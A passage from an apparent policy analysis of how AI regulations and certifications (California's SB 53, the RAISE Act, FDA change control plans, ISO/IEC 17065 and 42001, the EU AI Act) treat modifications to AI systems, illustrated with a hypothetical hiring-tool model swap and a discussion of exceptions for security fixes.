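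The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to require a new report. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore hold a company to its own definition, and two companies can treat the same kind of update differently. A developer that set a very high threshold would not obviously break the law, but its competitors and critics could see the threshold.

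New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Change plans for medical devices

American manufacturers normally need a new FDA authorisation before they significantly change a medical device. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again.

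FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it completed in December 2024, asks for three documents:

- a description of the modifications, which should be specific and limited in number
- a modification protocol, which sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each modification, and how the update will reach users
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

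If a new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. The modified device must also keep its original intended use.

One early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It guides the user in moving the probe and checks whether the image is good enough. FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress had changed the law, and later pointed out that the manufacturer had used a change control plan. Such plans suit this kind of device well because experts can judge images from the old and new versions by the same criteria.

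This approach suits general-purpose models less well. A company cannot easily list the changes it will make to a chatbot next year, or choose pass marks for every use its customers may find. It could still plan for parts of the service, for example by committing to repeat a fixed set of safety tests after each new system prompt and to keep the old prompt if any result got worse by more than a stated amount. The reasoning about drift implies that the plan should compare every version with the one the regulator assessed.

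### What ISO certificates cover

Private product certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17065. Its clause on changes requires them to consider any change that affects a certification, including changes the client makes, and decide how to respond. The certifier may have to evaluate the product again, make a new certification decision or issue a revised certificate. If the certifier omits any of these steps, it must record why. An outsider who later investigates a mismatch can then see whether the certifier considered the change and dismissed it or never heard of it.

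A different kind of certificate, based on ISO/IEC 42001 (published in December 2023), covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control its work on AI. The standard requires the organisation to assess risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers who audit these systems.

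An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a company, not to any version of its AI models. The auditor checks that the company has a procedure for assessing changes and follows it, and may look at a few products as examples. The company can replace all its models the day after certification and keep the certificate. This is reasonable for a certificate about a company, but a customer who sees "ISO 42001 certified" on a product page could easily mistake it for a test result.

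The harmonised standard of October 2026 also concerns quality management and has the same limit. Meeting the standard may help a company show that it controls changes properly, but cannot show that a particular changed system is accurate or fair.

### A hiring tool gets a new language model

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The vendor has assessed it under the AI Act and obtained a product certificate from a private certifier. In March 2028 the vendor replaces the language model inside the software with a newer one from another developer but keeps the product's name. Schnurr discusses a similar case and concludes that whether the changed system must be assessed again depends on what the initial assessment anticipated.

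The vendor should therefore look first at its own documentation. If the initial assessment set out which kinds of model the vendor might use, and which accuracy and bias tests each would have to pass, a replacement that passes them is a planned change. A sentence such as "we may update the underlying model" should not be enough, because it places no limit on what the new model may do. But the definition sets no explicit minimum level of detail, so a vendor might try to rely on such a sentence.

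If the vendor did not plan for the change, it has to find out whether the change affects compliance. It can run both versions on the same archived applications. Suppose the new version agrees with experienced recruiters in 85% of cases, up from 81%. The old version shortlisted 30% of each sex, but the new one shortlists 24% of women and 32% of men. The tool is more accurate on average, but it may no longer meet the Act's requirements on bias. The vendor would need about 490 applications from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. It also needs a working copy of the old version, which it may lose if the previous model's developer withdraws that model.

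No notified body reviews the vendor's conclusion, because hiring tools are among the systems that providers assess themselves. The Commission has the power to require outside assessment for them, and could use it if self-assessment proves ineffective. The rules treat the same replacement in different ways:

| Rule | Who decides whether the new model matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The vendor | New self-assessment, unless the first one planned for the change or compliance is unaffected |
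| EU code of practice | The language model's developer | A report on the model, with no test of the hiring tool |
| California's SB 53 | The language model's developer | A public report on the model, with no test of the hiring tool |
| Product certificate under ISO/IEC 17065 | The certifier, if the vendor reports the change | Further evaluation, or a recorded reason for leaving it out |
| Management certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor, under its own procedure | The certificate stays valid |

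If the vendor had sold the tool before December 2027 and relied on the grace period, the new model would probably count as a significant change to the design. The vendor would then have to carry out its first full assessment.

Employers may have trouble noticing the replacement. The provider must register the tool in an EU database under its trade name and "any additional unambiguous reference" that identifies it, and must keep the entry up to date. Since the name is the same, an employer would have to check that reference, much as an inspector reads a car's software number under UN Regulation 156. This works only if the provider chose a reference that changes with the model. Employers can also check the instructions for use, which must list the changes the provider determined in advance.

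The vendor may not know that the model has changed. If it connects to the model under a general name, the model's developer can switch the vendor to a newer version overnight. The AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The vendor should use this agreement to insist on a dated model version and advance notice before that version is withdrawn.

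An employer can take over the vendor's duties without meaning to. If it substantially modifies the system, for instance by connecting a different model, it becomes the provider of the changed system and must assess it. The original vendor must help with documentation, known faults and access for testing. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on the employer to tell the vendor about the modification, so the vendor may go on describing the tool as it was before the change.

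### Cost and delayed security fixes

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave providers more time. Schnurr has the narrower concern that if "substantial modification" covers too much, providers may stop improving their systems to avoid another round of paperwork. CERRE discloses that its series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which might all benefit from a narrow reading of the term, but says they bear no responsibility for the paper.

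The concern is legitimate, because users of a hiring tool are better off if its mistakes are corrected every month rather than every year. But providers control much of the cost. A provider that automates its tests, plans its updates and keeps the old version for comparison can reassess a new model far more cheaply than one that starts from scratch each time. Providers should run most of those tests before a release anyway. The cost is harder to justify for a small company whose supplier replaces the language model every few months, since the company has to repeat the work on the supplier's schedule.

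Security fixes are a stronger case for an exception. If attackers discover a prompt that makes a model reveal applicants' personal data, each day spent on reassessment leaves those people exposed. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, a security update that reduces risk and doesn't change the product's purpose generally does not count as a substantial modification. In draft Commission guidance that Schnurr describes, the test is whether an update opens new routes for attack, or makes known risks more likely or more serious. Schnurr recommends this method for the AI Act, but not the thresholds, because the Cyber Resilience Act deals only with cybersecurity.

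A security fix can also make an AI system worse at ordinary work, as cyber safeguards apparently did with Claude Fable 5.1. A filter that stops a hiring tool from leaking personal data might block CVs that mention medical conditions, and so exclude disabled applicants. The developer could install an urgent fix at once, notify the assessor the same day and complete the affected tests within a fixed period, keeping the old version ready in case the updated system fails them. Without the time limit, a developer could call any unwelcome change a security fix and never test it.
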